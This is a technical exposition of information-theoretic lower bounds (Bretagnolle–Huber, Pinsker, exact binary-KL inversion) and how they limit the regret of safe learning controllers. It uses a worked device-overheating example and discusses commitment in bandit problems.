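Jean Bretagnolle and Catherine Huber published a bound in 1978 that never becomes empty. Rogers (2018), in *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds*, gives a short proof, which rests on two steps:

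$$\int \min(p,q)\,\int \max(p,q) \;\ge\; \left(\int \sqrt{pq}\right)^2 \;\ge\; e^{-D}.$$

The first step follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, since the smaller density times the larger one is $pq$. For the second, we write $\int\sqrt{pq}$ as the average of $e^{-\frac12\log(p/q)}$ under $P$. The exponential function is convex, so this average is at least $e^{-D/2}$.

The first integral on the left is $1 - \mathrm{TV}$ and the second is $1 + \mathrm{TV}$, which gives $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-D}}$. Rogers uses only the fact that the second integral is at most 2, and gets the form that most proofs quote:

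$$1 - \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \ge \tfrac12 e^{-D}.$$

In *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017), Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz raise the constant from 0.5 to $e^{-1/e}$, about 0.69. They prove the inequality for two biased coins, then extend it to all distributions using the data-processing inequality.

The table gives each inequality's lower bound on the sum of the two errors, and the true minimum for a fixed number of normal readings.

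| Divergence (nats) | Pinsker | $\tfrac12 e^{-D}$ | $0.69\,e^{-D}$ | True minimum, normal readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.068 | 0.094 | 0.32 |
| 4 | empty | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.16 |
| 8 | empty | 0.00017 | 0.00023 | 0.046 |

Pinsker's inequality is tighter than the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality at small divergences. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) puts the crossover with the square-root form of Bretagnolle–Huber at about 1.6 nats. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes that above 2 nats the Bretagnolle–Huber bounds are much sharper and behave correctly as the divergence goes to infinity.

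The last column falls only about as fast as $e^{-D/4}$ because it describes a fixed number of readings. Wald's sequential test reaches the same small error rates with about a quarter of the evidence on average, so the exponent in $e^{-D}$ is right for stopped records, which are the ones that matter here.

### Using one event

Total variation covers every event at once, but a lower bound usually concerns only one. For that event, with probability $a$ under $P$ and $b$ under $Q$, the data-processing inequality already states that

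$$d(a,b) \le D.$$

One can solve this binary KL inequality for the unknown probability without relaxing it. The inequality has no closed-form inverse, but a computer solves it immediately. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that it is always at least as tight as any of its relaxations.

The test from the previous section, which had to be right 99% of the time, shows the difference. The exact inequality required 36 readings on average, and the simpler form that Kaufmann and colleagues use required 30. Rogers derives $\log(1/(8\delta))$ from Bretagnolle–Huber, which gives 21. Part of that loss is avoidable, because the proof caps the larger error at $2\delta$ although the test guarantees $\delta$. Using $\delta$ raises the number to 26. Pinsker's inequality gives 16, and would still give 16 if the test had to be right 99.9999% of the time,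 because the divergence it requires never exceeds 2 nats. For this reason, Kaufmann and colleagues warn against using Pinsker's inequality when an event has probability close to 0 or 1.

The same inequality also works for quantities other than events. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, prove that

$$d\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Z],\,\mathbb{E}_Q[Z]\big) \le D$$

for any $Z$ between 0 and 1 that the record determines, such as the share of rounds that a controller spends at full command. Their proof adds a random number $x$, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of everything else, and considers the event $x \le Z$. This event has probability $\mathbb{E}[Z]$, and the extra number adds no divergence because it has the same distribution in both environments.

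### Why safety makes the errors asymmetric

Le Cam's bound adds the two error probabilities, which makes sense if the errors are about equally bad, but for a safe learner they are very different. Let $P$ now belong to the target and $Q$ to the alternative, and let $A$ be the event that the learner acts boldly. A policy is permitted only if its probability of acting boldly under the alternative, $Q(A)$, is at most $\alpha$. Failing to act boldly under the target only reduces reward, so its probability, $P(A^c)$, has no limit.

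One can still use Le Cam's bound here. The errors add up to at least $\tfrac12 e^{-D}$ and one of them is at most $\alpha$, so the learner fails to act boldly under the target with probability at least

$$\tfrac12 e^{-D} - \alpha.$$

This is correct but loose, because total variation depends on the difference $a - b$, which hardly changes when $b$ falls from one in a hundred to one in a hundred million. Over the same range, the likelihood ratio that the learner needs before it can act boldly grows by a factor of a million. Binary KL reflects this growth because it contains the ratio $a/b$.

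The exact bound is the smallest target-side failure probability compatible with divergence $D$ and allowance $\alpha$. Saligrama defines it in a form equivalent to

$$\psi_\alpha(D) = \min\{\,1 - a \;:\; \alpha \le a \le 1,\; d(a,\alpha) \le D\,\}.$$

The bound still holds if the policy's probability $b$ of acting boldly under the alternative is smaller than $\alpha$. When $b \le \alpha \le a$, lowering $b$ moves it further from $a$ and increases $d(a,b)$. Therefore $d(a,\alpha) \le d(a,b) \le D$, so $1-a$ is at least $\psi_\alpha(D)$. If $a$ is below $\alpha$, the learner almost never acts boldly and the bound holds trivially.

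### One nat of evidence and an allowance of $10^{-8}$

Suppose the record carries at most 1 nat, as it does for the device with a margin of two full-command readings, and $\alpha = 10^{-8}$, which is $T^{-2}$ for 10,000 rounds. The explicit form gives

$$\tfrac12 e^{-1} - 10^{-8} = 0.18.$$

Solving $d(a, 10^{-8}) = 1$ exactly gives $a = 0.068$, so the learner fails to act boldly in at least 93% of the runs in which acting boldly would have been better.

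With $\alpha = 0.01$, the explicit form gives 0.17 and the exact form gives 0.64. Making the allowance a million times stricter changes the explicit bound by one percentage point and the exact bound by 29 percentage points.

If we know only $D$ and $\alpha$, 0.93 is the best possible bound. Suppose the sensor is a green light that comes on for 6.8% of healthy devices and for one worn device in 100 million. The divergence of healthy from worn is then 1 nat, and a controller that runs at full command only when the light comes on attains the bound exactly.

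The device's actual sensor is less helpful. If a test on two full-command readings may clear at most one worn device in 100 million, even the best such test clears only about one healthy device in 74,000, so the true failure probability is above 0.9999. The divergence is the same as with the green light, but normal readings spread it in small amounts over all runs, while the green light concentrates it in a few runs, with almost 16 nats in each. A divergence cap alone cannot exclude the concentrated case. Anyone who knows the distribution of the likelihood ratio can get a stronger bound by using it directly.

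### A bound for use by hand

Numerical inversion gives the best constant but no formula. To get one, we split the binary KL into three terms, as Garivier and colleagues do:

$$d(a,b) = a\log\frac1b + (1-a)\log\frac1{1-b} - h(a), \qquad h(a) = a\log\frac1a + (1-a)\log\frac1{1-a}.$$

The middle term is never negative, so we can drop it. The last term is the entropy of a biased coin, which is at most $\log 2$. Since $b \le \alpha$, this leaves $D \ge a\log(1/\alpha) - \log 2$, or

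$$a \;\le\; \frac{D + \log 2}{\log(1/\alpha)}.$$

This inequality caps the probability that the learner acts boldly under the target. For a divergence of 1 nat and $\alpha = 10^{-8}$, the cap is $1.69/18.42 = 0.092$, so the learner fails to act boldly at least 90.8% of the time. Gerchinovitz and colleagues derive the inequality as the one-pair case of Fano's inequality, which covers many alternatives at once.

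If $D$ stays bounded while $\alpha$ goes to zero, the cap also goes to zero, so the learner almost never acts boldly. But the cap falls slowly. With $D = 1$ nat and $\alpha = T^{-2}$, it is 12% for a thousand rounds and 6% for a million.

The simplification loses little. Gerchinovitz and colleagues also show that $d(a,\alpha) \le a\log(1/\alpha)$ whenever $a \ge \alpha$, so the exact solution is at least $D/\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 0.054 in this example. The exact solution, 0.068, lies between the values given by the two formulas.

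A few repetitions remove most of the remaining slack. Put the first cap into the entropy $h$ in place of $\log 2$, and compute

$$a_{\text{new}} = \frac{D + h(a_{\text{old}})}{\log(1/\alpha)}.$$

In the example, the cap goes from 0.092 to 0.071 and then to 0.068. Every step gives a valid bound if the starting value is below one half, where $h$ is increasing. A program should also work with $\alpha$ directly instead of first computing $1-\alpha$, because double-precision arithmetic rounds $1 - 10^{-17}$ to 1.

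One can also turn the inequality around and ask how unsafe a policy must be if it acts boldly with probability $a$ under the target:

$$b \ge \exp\left(-\frac{D + \log 2}{a}\right).$$

A controller that has 1 nat and runs half of all healthy devices at full command must also run at least 3.4% of worn ones that way. Bretagnolle–Huber and Pinsker give negative lower bounds here, so they do not show that this controller is unsafe. *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification* (2026) uses the inequality in the same direction to show that an algorithm that stops in a certain way more than half the time in one bandit must also do so with some minimum probability in a comparison bandit.

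### Choosing an inequality

The choice of inequality depends mainly on whether one of the two probabilities is tiny. The table shows the lower bound on the target-side failure probability for $\alpha = 10^{-8}$. Ordentlich and Weinberger's refined Pinsker inequality, in the fourth row, gives $a \le \alpha + \sqrt{D/\log(1/\alpha)}$ for allowances this small.

| Inequality | 1 nat | 5 nats | 10 nats |
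|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12 e^{-D} - \alpha$ | 0.18 | 0.0034 | 0.00002 |
| $0.69\,e^{-D} - \alpha$ | 0.25 | 0.0047 | 0.00003 |
| Pinsker | 0.29 | empty | empty |
| Refined Pinsker | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| $1 - (D+\log 2)/\log(1/\alpha)$ | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Exact inversion | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

When a safety requirement caps one probability at a tiny $\alpha$, the logarithmic bound shows how the answer scales, and inverting the binary KL numerically gives the final figure. When both errors are of ordinary size, Pinsker is convenient for divergences up to about 1.5 nats, and Bretagnolle–Huber (with the constant 0.69) is the better choice above that.

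Estimating a mean from $n$ normal readings involves two ordinary errors. Rogers uses the $\tfrac12 e^{-D}$ form to prove that every estimator has a worst-case mean squared error of at least $\sigma^2/(8en)$, about 1/22 of the sample average's error. The same argument with Pinsker's inequality gives a larger fraction, 1/13.5, because the best pair of means to compare is less than 1 nat apart. Using the exact total variation gives about 1/6. All three bounds have the right rate, $\sigma^2/n$, which is enough for many purposes.

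A lower bound can become looser after the inequality is chosen. *The Sample Complexity of Multiple Change Point Identification under Bandit Feedback* (2026) starts from a binary KL with a success probability of $1-2\delta$, then lowers that probability to one half before simplifying. The coefficient of $\log(1/\delta)$ is then one half instead of close to 1, so the bound has the correct growth rate but requires only half as much evidence as it could when $\delta$ is small.

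In a safe-learning bound, a final constant that barely depends on $\alpha$ is a sign that the inequality was poorly chosen. The usual example is the factor $\tfrac12 e^{-D}$. It can mislead because it becomes useless at exactly the same divergence as the logarithmic bound, $\log\frac{1}{2\alpha}$, or 17.7 nats for $\alpha = 10^{-8}$. From that point on, neither bound rules out a learner that acts boldly in every run under the target, but at almost all smaller divergences the two give different results. To act boldly in 90% of runs under the target, the learner needs at least 1.6 nats according to the explicit form and 16.3 according to the exact one. At half a nat per full-command reading, that means at least 4 readings or 33.

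## When the learner commits, and what it knows by then

A controller that needs 33 readings to act boldly must have them all before it chooses the bold action. The divergence $D$ in the inequalities above should therefore measure only the evidence available at that moment. To compute $D$, we must first specify which action is bold.

### The first action that rules out a safe continuation

Saligrama calls this action *commitment*. Fix a target and an alternative. After a history $h$, some actions leave at least one safe continuation under the alternative, meaning a way to choose all later actions so that no violation occurs through round $T$. Let $V_t(h)$ be the set of these actions. The commitment time is the first round in which the learner picks an action outside it:

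$$\tau = \min\{\,t \le T : u_t \notin V_t(H_{t-1})\,\},$$

with $\tau = T+1$ if the learner never does so.

In the device example, the target is a healthy device and the alternative is a worn one. The controller can always idle, which uses no headroom, so a safe continuation exists as long as the squared commands add up to at most 2. The controller commits when it issues the first command that takes the sum above 2. Suppose it has used commands of 1 and 0.8, whose squares add up to 1.64. A third command of 0.6 would bring the sum to exactly 2, and the controller could still idle safely for the rest of the run. A third command of 0.7 would commit the controller, because it would bring the sum to 2.13.

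The definition depends only on what would happen under the alternative, even when the target is the true environment. The command of 0.7 does not harm a healthy device, but the controller has still committed, because the same command would have overheated a worn one.

On the device, commitment and the accident happen in the same round. In other systems, the accident may come much later. If heat took several rounds to build up, a worn device could no longer be saved once the total exceeded 2, but the controller would keep collecting readings until the device overheated. Those later readings cannot help it avoid the accident, so the count has to stop at commitment.

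### The stopped record

The *stopped record* contains everything the learner has seen up to commitment, including the committing action but not its outcome:

$$S = (\tau,\; H_{\tau-1},\; u_\tau).$$

If the learner never commits, the record contains all $T$ rounds, with a blank in place of the committing action.

Suppose a controller uses full command twice, gets readings of $-0.3$ and $0.4$, and then chooses a command of 0.5. Its stopped record consists of the number 3, the first two commands with their readings, and the command of 0.5. The record omits the third reading because the controller chose the third command without it.

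The record must include the committing action because the data-processing inequality applies only to events the record determines, and the event of interest is that the learner commits. Suppose the policy tosses a coin in round three to choose between 0 and 0.5. The first two rounds alone do not determine whether it commits, but the chosen command does.

### The stopped identity

Let $p(y_t \mid H_{t-1}, u_t)$ be the density of the next reading under the target and $q(y_t \mid H_{t-1}, u_t)$ its density under the alternative. Let $k_t$ be the KL divergence between these two distributions, given the history and the chosen action. On the device, $k_t = u_t^2/2$. Saligrama proves that the distributions of the stopped record, $P^{\text{pre}}$ under the target and $Q^{\text{pre}}$ under the alternative, satisfy

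$$D(P^{\text{pre}}\,\|\,Q^{\text{pre}}) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{t < \tau\}\; k_t\right].$$

The inequality $t < \tau$ is strict, so the sum leaves out the round of commitment.

To prove this, we write the density under the target of a record that ends with commitment in round $m$:

$$\left[\;\prod_{t<m} \pi(u_t \mid H_{t-1})\; p(y_t \mid H_{t-1}, u_t)\right] \pi(u_m \mid H_{m-1}).$$

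Under the alternative, $q$ replaces $p$ and everything else stays the same. In the ratio of the two densities, the policy's factors cancel as before, including the last one, which belongs to the committing action. The commitment time contributes no factor of its own, because the rest of the record determines it. The log-likelihood ratio is therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{t<\tau\}\,\log\frac{p(y_t \mid H_{t-1},u_t)}{q(y_t \mid H_{t-1},u_t)}.$$

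A run without commitment has $\tau = T+1$ and fits the same formula.

We now average this sum under the target. Once the learner has chosen $u_t$, we know whether $t < \tau$, but $y_t$ has not yet arrived. So given $H_{t-1}$ and $u_t$, the indicator is constant and the logarithm it multiplies has mean $k_t$. Summing over the rounds gives the identity. The argument resembles the proof of Wald's identity, but the readings need not be independent or come from a single distribution. It does require absolute continuity for the readings before commitment.

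Most versions of this identity include one more term. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, counts every pull up to and including the one at the stopping time, and the chain rule in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) does the same. That is correct for a tester who looks at the last observation and then decides to stop. A safe learner decides first, so its record lacks the term

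$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\mathbf{1}\{\tau \le T\}\; k_\tau\big],$$

which is the evidence produced by the committing action.

On the device, this term is at most half a nat, but elsewhere it can be infinite. Suppose an overheated device visibly shuts down. A worn device then shuts down in the round of commitment, and a healthy one keeps running. A device still running after that round is certainly healthy, so $k_\tau$ is infinite. If a policy has any chance of committing under the target, the sum that includes this term is infinite too, and no lower bound follows from it. The strict sum doesn't change, because the controller sees whether the device shuts down only after taking the risk.

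### One nat, however long the run

The stopped divergence depends on the policy. A lower bound has to cover all permitted policies, so Saligrama takes the largest value that any of them can reach and calls it the *precommitment information*:

$$I_{\text{pre}}(T) = \sup_{\pi\ \text{uniformly safe}} D(P^{\text{pre}}\,\|\,Q^{\text{pre}}).$$

Here the policies have to be safe in both the target and the alternative.

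For the device, the calculation takes one line. In every round before commitment, the squared commands so far add up to at most 2, so

$$\sum_{t<\tau} k_t \;=\; \frac12 \sum_{t<\tau} u_t^2 \;\le\; 1 .$$

The precommitment information is therefore at most 1 nat, regardless of the number of rounds. A controller that uses full command twice and then idles reaches this limit exactly. Because the inequality holds in every run, no strategy for reacting to the readings can exceed 1 nat.

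Even a controller that ignores the safety requirement has at most 1 nat of evidence when it commits. The requirement limits how often a controller with so little evidence may commit on a worn device.

In other systems the restriction to safe policies also limits the evidence. One of Saligrama's examples is a regulator with two control channels, one of which uses up safety margin only under the target. The requirement to be safe under the target as well limits what the regulator can learn from that channel. The definition of commitment alone would not, because using the channel never counts as commitment.

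For a general wear value $\theta$, starting headroom $d_0$ and noise level $\sigma$, the cap for a healthy target is $\theta d_0/(2\sigma^2)$. The cap is lower when the alternative is less worn. With $\theta = 0.5$, the controller can spend twice as much before it commits, a total of 4 instead of 2, but each reading provides a quarter as much evidence, so the cap falls to half a nat.

### Evidence that arrives too late

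On the device, the lower bound no longer holds if the record is the whole run, even though the learner eventually sees all of it.

Let $a$ be the probability that a controller commits on a healthy device in a run of 1,000 rounds, and let $\alpha = 10^{-6}$ be the largest probability with which it may commit on a worn one. Up to commitment it has at most 1 nat. It cannot commit before round three, so at most 998 readings remain, at half a nat each. The divergence between the full records is therefore at most $1 + 499a$, and the data-processing inequality gives

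$$d(a,\,10^{-6}) \;\le\; 1 + 499\,a .$$

The left side is at most $13.8\,a$ when $a$ is at least $\alpha$, so the inequality holds for every such $a$. Even $a = 1$ satisfies it, so it does not rule out a controller that runs every healthy device at full command. With the stopped record, the right side is only 1, and the inequality gives $a \le 0.095$, so the controller holds back on at least 90% of healthy devices.

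Both inequalities are correct, but the one for the full run is useless because its right side grows with the probability it is supposed to limit. The more often the controller commits, the more evidence it collects afterwards. Saligrama points out that the complete trajectory may identify a system only through observations that arrive after commitment.

### Choosing the event when failure is a matter of chance

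So far, an action has either left a safe continuation or not. Random disturbances make this distinction less clear. If they are normally distributed, for example, every action may carry a tiny probability of failure, and then no perfectly safe continuation ever exists. Under the literal definition, the learner then commits in the first round whatever it does, so its probability of committing under the alternative is 1 and the lower bound is vacuous.

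Saligrama's theorem allows any definition of commitment that depends only on the learner's history and chosen action, not just the literal one. The analyst then has to bound $\alpha$, the largest probability with which a uniformly safe policy can commit under the alternative.

One suitable set comes from an appendix to *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022). It calls a state and action *p-irrecoverable* if the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at least $p$ even under the best continuation. For a lower bound, we can compute this probability under the alternative, given the learner's history in place of the state, and count violations only through round $T$. Commitment is then the first $p$-irrecoverable action. After it, a violation occurs with probability at least $p$ whatever the learner does, so

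$$\eta \;\ge\; \mathbb{P}(\text{violation}) \;\ge\; p\;\mathbb{P}(\text{commitment}), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \alpha \le \frac{\eta}{p}.$$

If the analyst instead counts violations at any later time, a commitment shortly before round $T$ may cause a violation only after the run has ended. The rapid failure assumption in the same appendix would deal with this. Under that assumption, a $p$-irrecoverable action is followed by an unsafe state within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$, whatever the later actions. Then $\alpha$ is at most $\eta/q$ for commitments at least $H$ rounds before the end.

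A small change to the device shows how to choose $p$. Suppose a worn device starts with a random amount of headroom that the controller never sees, uniform between 1.5 and 2.5. If the squared commands add up to a value $E$ in that range, the device overheats with probability $E - 1.5$. Under the literal definition, the controller commits as soon as $E$ exceeds 1.5. But with $\eta = 10^{-6}$, it may safely let $E$ reach 1.500001 on every worn device, so it commits every time and $\alpha$ is 1. With a threshold $p$, it commits when $E$ reaches $1.5 + p$. The last column of the table gives the largest probability of committing on a healthy device, calculated from $(D + \log 2)/\log(1/\alpha)$.

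| Threshold $p$ | Total at commitment | Evidence before it (nats) | Bound on $\alpha$ | Cap on committing when healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.51 | 0.76 | $10^{-4}$ | 15.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.80 | $10^{-5}$ | 13.0% |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.88 | $4\times10^{-6}$ | 12.6% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 12.9% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.25 | $10^{-6}$ | 14.1% |

A low threshold stops the record earlier, which reduces the evidence, but it also loosens the bound on $\alpha$. The result depends on $\alpha$ only through its logarithm, so it hardly changes over a wide range of thresholds, and $p = 1/2$ is a reasonable first try. The threshold also affects how much reward a learner can earn without committing, though in this example that amount varies only from 39 to 50 units over 1,000 rounds.

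Engineers who build safe learning systems need a similar quantity and usually estimate it. *Recovery RL* (2020) trains a function, called a "safety critic", to estimate the discounted probability of a future violation from a given state and action, and uses it to decide when a separate recovery policy should take over. The critic is a sensible guide to where the learner might commit in a complicated system, but it can't replace the calculation in a proof because it evaluates only the agent's current policy, and a better continuation might still avoid the violation. Its fitted estimates also contain errors.

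### Committing to an arm

In the bandit literature, "commitment" usually means that the learner settles on one arm and plays it for the rest of the run. In *Fast and Regret Optimal Best Arm Identification*, Zhang and Ying (2023) study how early a learner can commit without giving up reward. The goal in their problem, which they call ROBAI, is an algorithm whose regret grows at the lowest possible rate, whose probability of committing to a wrong arm is of order $1/T$, and whose expected commitment time is as short as possible.

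The problem has two versions. In the first, the learner fixes the commitment time before the first round and knows a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the others. The algorithm EOCP ("explore optimistically, then commit pessimistically") explores for order $\log T$ rounds, each time pulling the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, then commits to the arm with the highest lower confidence bound. In the second version, the learner knows nothing about the gap and decides from the data when to stop exploring. The adaptive variant, EOCP-UG, stops once it has pulled one arm about $\log T$ times as often as every other arm, which takes at most order $\log^2 T$ rounds on average.

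For two normal arms with gap $\Delta$, Zhang and Ying prove lower bounds on the commitment time of any algorithm with these regret and error guarantees:

$$T_c = \Omega\!\left(\frac{\log T}{\Delta^2}\right)\ \text{(fixed)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T_c] = \Omega\!\left(\frac{\log^{2-c} T}{\Delta^2}\right)\ \text{(adaptive)}.$$

The regret differs from its asymptotic value $2\log(T)/\Delta$ by an amount of order $\log^c T$, where $c$ is between 0 and 1.

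The proof uses the lemma of Kaufmann and colleagues, and a short calculation shows where the exponent $2-c$ comes from. Take a second bandit in which the better arm is worse by $x\Delta$ and the other arm is better by slightly more than $(1-x)\Delta$, so that they change places. Let $N_1$ and $N_2$ be the expected pulls of the better and the worse arm before commitment. To be wrong with probability at most about $1/T$ in both bandits, the learner needs roughly

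$$N_1\,\frac{x^2\Delta^2}{2} + N_2\,\frac{(1-x)^2\Delta^2}{2} \;\ge\; \log T .$$

Low regret means few pulls of the worse arm, so $N_2\Delta^2/2$ is at most $\log T + C\log^c T$ for some constant $C$. For small $x$, the second term then falls short of $\log T$ by at least about $2x\log T - C\log^c T$. Pulls of the better arm have to make up the difference, and each contributes only $x^2\Delta^2/2$. Setting $x = C\log^{c-1}T$ shows that $N_1$ must be of order $\Delta^{-2}\log^{2-c}T$. The two arms in the second bandit are almost equal, so a learner that knows a lower limit on the gap can ignore that bandit, which is why EOCP can stop so much earlier.

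EOCP matches the lower bound for a fixed commitment time. For EOCP-UG, $c$ is at most one half, so the lower bound is of order $\log^{1.5}T$ and the upper bound is of order $\log^2 T$. Zhang and Ying do not resolve this difference, but they suspect their analysis is loose. Their simulations support this suspicion. With a million rounds and a gap of 0.5, the leading term of the upper bound for EOCP-UG is about 6,100 rounds, but both algorithms stopped exploring after roughly 1,000.

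Having to commit can also raise the regret. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016) prove in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* that a learner that alternates between two arms with normally distributed rewards until it commits has at least twice the asymptotic regret of the best learner that does not have to commit. Zhang and Ying's algorithms avoid this doubling because they pull the worse arm much less often while exploring, rather than alternating.

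Sometimes an outside event determines when the learner must commit. Jiang, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Experimentation and Commitment under Reward Shifts*, give the example of a web platform testing interface designs before a new privacy law takes effect. The platform can experiment for $N$ of $T$ rounds and must then keep one of $K$ designs, even though the law changes what each design is worth. When the experiment is short, the best achievable worst-case regret is of order $T\sqrt{K/N}$, up to logarithmic factors. When few rounds remain after the law takes effect, it is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, as in an ordinary bandit.

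In all these problems, a wrong commitment reduces reward but endangers nothing. If a learner commits to the wrong one of two arms with probability $1/T$, the expected loss from that mistake is at most $\Delta$ over the whole run. Exploratory pulls are also harmless, so a learner that sets its own commitment time can wait until it has enough evidence. The device controller gets at most 1 nat of information however long it waits, but it has no deadline for committing.

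## From missing evidence to unavoidable loss

With at most 1 nat of evidence and a strict safety rule, the device controller will rarely commit. How much reward it loses as a result depends on how much it can earn without committing. Saligrama combines evidence, safety and reward in a theorem about one target and one alternative. The theorem measures evidence by the precommitment information $I_{\text{pre}}(T)$, and safety and reward by separate quantities based on the same definition of commitment.

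### The commitment allowance

Let $A$ be the event that the learner commits at some point in the $T$ rounds. The *commitment allowance* is the largest probability with which a uniformly safe policy may commit under the alternative:

$$\alpha_T = \sup_{\pi\ \text{uniformly safe}} \mathbb{P}_{\theta'}^{\pi}(A).$$

Here $\theta$ is the target, $\theta'$ is the alternative, and the policies must be safe in both. A policy that is safe on a larger class containing this pair is also safe on the pair, so the theorem applies to it.

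Committing overheats a worn device, so $\alpha_T$ is at most $\eta$. It equals $\eta$ because a controller could toss a coin before round one, run at full command with probability $\eta$ and idle otherwise, and still meet the safety requirement. In systems where the exact allowance $\alpha_T$ is hard to compute, any upper bound on it can be used instead, such as $\eta/p$ from the threshold definition of commitment.

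### The noncommitment regret profile

The *noncommitment regret profile* is the least regret under the target for uniformly safe policies that fail to commit with probability at least $q$:

$$\rho_T(q) = \inf\left\{\,R_T(\pi;\theta) \;:\; \pi\ \text{uniformly safe},\;\; \mathbb{P}_\theta^\pi(\text{no commitment}) \ge q \,\right\}.$$

If no policy qualifies, the profile is infinite. Raising $q$ leaves fewer policies to choose from, so the profile never decreases.

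At $q = 1$, the profile $\rho_T(q)$ is the regret of the best policy that never commits. For a healthy device over 10,000 rounds, such a policy earns at most $\sqrt{20{,}000} \approx 141$ units, while the oracle earns 10,000, so $\rho_T(1)$ is about 9,859. At $q = 0$, the condition on commitment no longer applies, and the profile is the least regret of any uniformly safe policy. We want to bound this number, but we cannot do so from the rewards alone. We also need a positive $q$ that applies to every permitted policy, which we get from the limit on evidence.

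### The theorem and its proof

For every policy $\pi$ that is uniformly safe for the pair,

$$R_T(\pi;\theta) \;\ge\; \rho_T\Big(\psi_{\alpha_T}\big(I_{\text{pre}}(T)\big)\Big).$$

Inverting the binary KL inequality gives the function $\psi_\alpha(D)$, which is the smallest probability of not committing under the target that is compatible with $D$ nats of evidence and an allowance of $\alpha$.

To prove the theorem, let $a$ be the probability that $\pi$ commits under the target and $b$ the probability that it commits under the alternative. Safety implies $b \le \alpha_T$ by the definition of the allowance.

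The information bound comes next. The stopped record determines whether the policy has committed, so the data-processing inequality applies to the event $A$:

$$d(a,b) \;\le\; D(P^{\text{pre}}\,\|\,Q^{\text{pre}}) \;\le\; I_{\text{pre}}(T).$$

The last step holds because $\pi$ is one of the policies in the supremum that defines $I_{\text{pre}}(T)$.

As shown when we introduced $\psi$, these two inequalities imply that $\pi$ fails to commit under the target with probability at least $q = \psi_{\alpha_T}(I_{\text{pre}}(T))$. Therefore $\pi$ is one of the policies over which $\rho_T(q)$ takes its infimum, so its regret is at least $\rho_T(q)$. Only this last step involves reward.

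The same proof works if a single policy's values replace the two suprema, so it can be used to judge a particular design. Suppose a controller for 10,000 rounds takes one full-command reading and then decides whether to commit. The reading provides half a nat of information, so with an allowance of $10^{-8}$ the controller commits on at most 3.5% of healthy devices and loses at least 9,509 units on average.

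If we replace $\psi$ by its Bretagnolle–Huber relaxation, we get the explicit form that Saligrama uses most:

$$R_T(\pi;\theta) \;\ge\; \rho_T\Big(\big[\tfrac12 e^{-I_{\text{pre}}(T)} - \alpha_T\big]_+\Big),$$

where $[x]_+$ means the larger of $x$ and 0.

### A linear bound on the profile

The profile is an optimisation over policies and rarely has a closed form. In most applications it is enough to show that it lies above a straight line:

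$$\rho_T(q) \;\ge\; \big[\,G_T\,q - \zeta_T\,\big]_+ .$$

The slope $G_T$ is the *oracle gap*, the part of the target's value that the learner can reach only by committing. The correction $\zeta_T$ should be small. Both follow from the system and are not assumptions of the theorem.

When rewards are deterministic, we can find the line by sorting runs into three groups. Suppose every safe run without commitment earns at most $V$ under the target, every safe run with commitment earns at most $B \ge V$, and no run of any kind earns more than $R_{\max} \ge B$. Let a policy fail to commit with probability $p \ge q$, and let $f \le \eta$ be its probability of a violation under the target. Let $x$ be the probability of a run that is both safe and free of commitment. Then $x \ge p - f$, and

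$$J_T(\pi;\theta) \;\le\; Vx + B(1-f-x) + R_{\max} f \;\le\; B - (B-V)\,q + (R_{\max}-V)\,\eta .$$

Subtracting this from the oracle's value $J_T^\star(\theta)$ gives Saligrama's pathwise lemma:

$$\rho_T(q) \;\ge\; \big[\,J_T^\star(\theta) - B + (B-V)\,q - (R_{\max}-V)\,\eta\,\big]_+ .$$

A natural choice for $B$ is the best reward available to someone who knows the target and is never allowed to violate safety. This reward is at most $J_T^\star(\theta)$, so the first two terms together are non-negative and we can drop them. That leaves the linear form with $G_T = B - V$ and $\zeta_T = R_{\max}\eta$.

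$J_T^\star(\theta)$ itself is the wrong choice for the cap $B$. It is an average over runs, including a small contribution from runs that use the risk allowance, so it need not cap the reward of any single run. The lemma also fails for noisy rewards, since a lucky run can exceed any sensible cap. The theorem still holds then, but one has to bound the profile in expectation.

For a healthy device, $B = R_{\max} = T$ and $V = \sqrt{2T}$. A healthy device cannot overheat, so $f$ is zero and the correction disappears. The general formula would subtract $T\eta$, which is 0.0001 units over 10,000 rounds.

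### The device over 10,000 rounds

We take a maximum command of 1, headroom of 2, wear of 1 in the alternative, and $\eta = T^{-2} = 10^{-8}$. The oracle gap is the 9,859 units found above. A controller needs about $\log 10^8 = 18.4$ nats to commit on nearly every healthy device, but it has only 1 nat.

For 1 nat and this allowance, the explicit and exact forms gave failure probabilities of 0.184 and 0.932. Multiplying these by the gap gives a regret of at least 1,813 units and at least 9,191 units, respectively. A safe controller can therefore earn at most 8,187 units on a healthy device according to the explicit form, and at most about 809 according to the exact form. Someone who saw only the 8,187 figure might reasonably spend months looking for a better controller.

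With the device's normal readings, the true loss is even larger. As noted earlier, the best test that uses the whole margin clears only about one healthy device in 74,000 at this allowance. No other way of dividing or timing the probes does better, because we could generate the readings of any such controller from one continuous noisy record that ends when the squared commands reach 2. A safe controller can therefore improve on permanent caution by at most $9{,}859/74{,}000 \approx 0.13$ units in 10,000 rounds.

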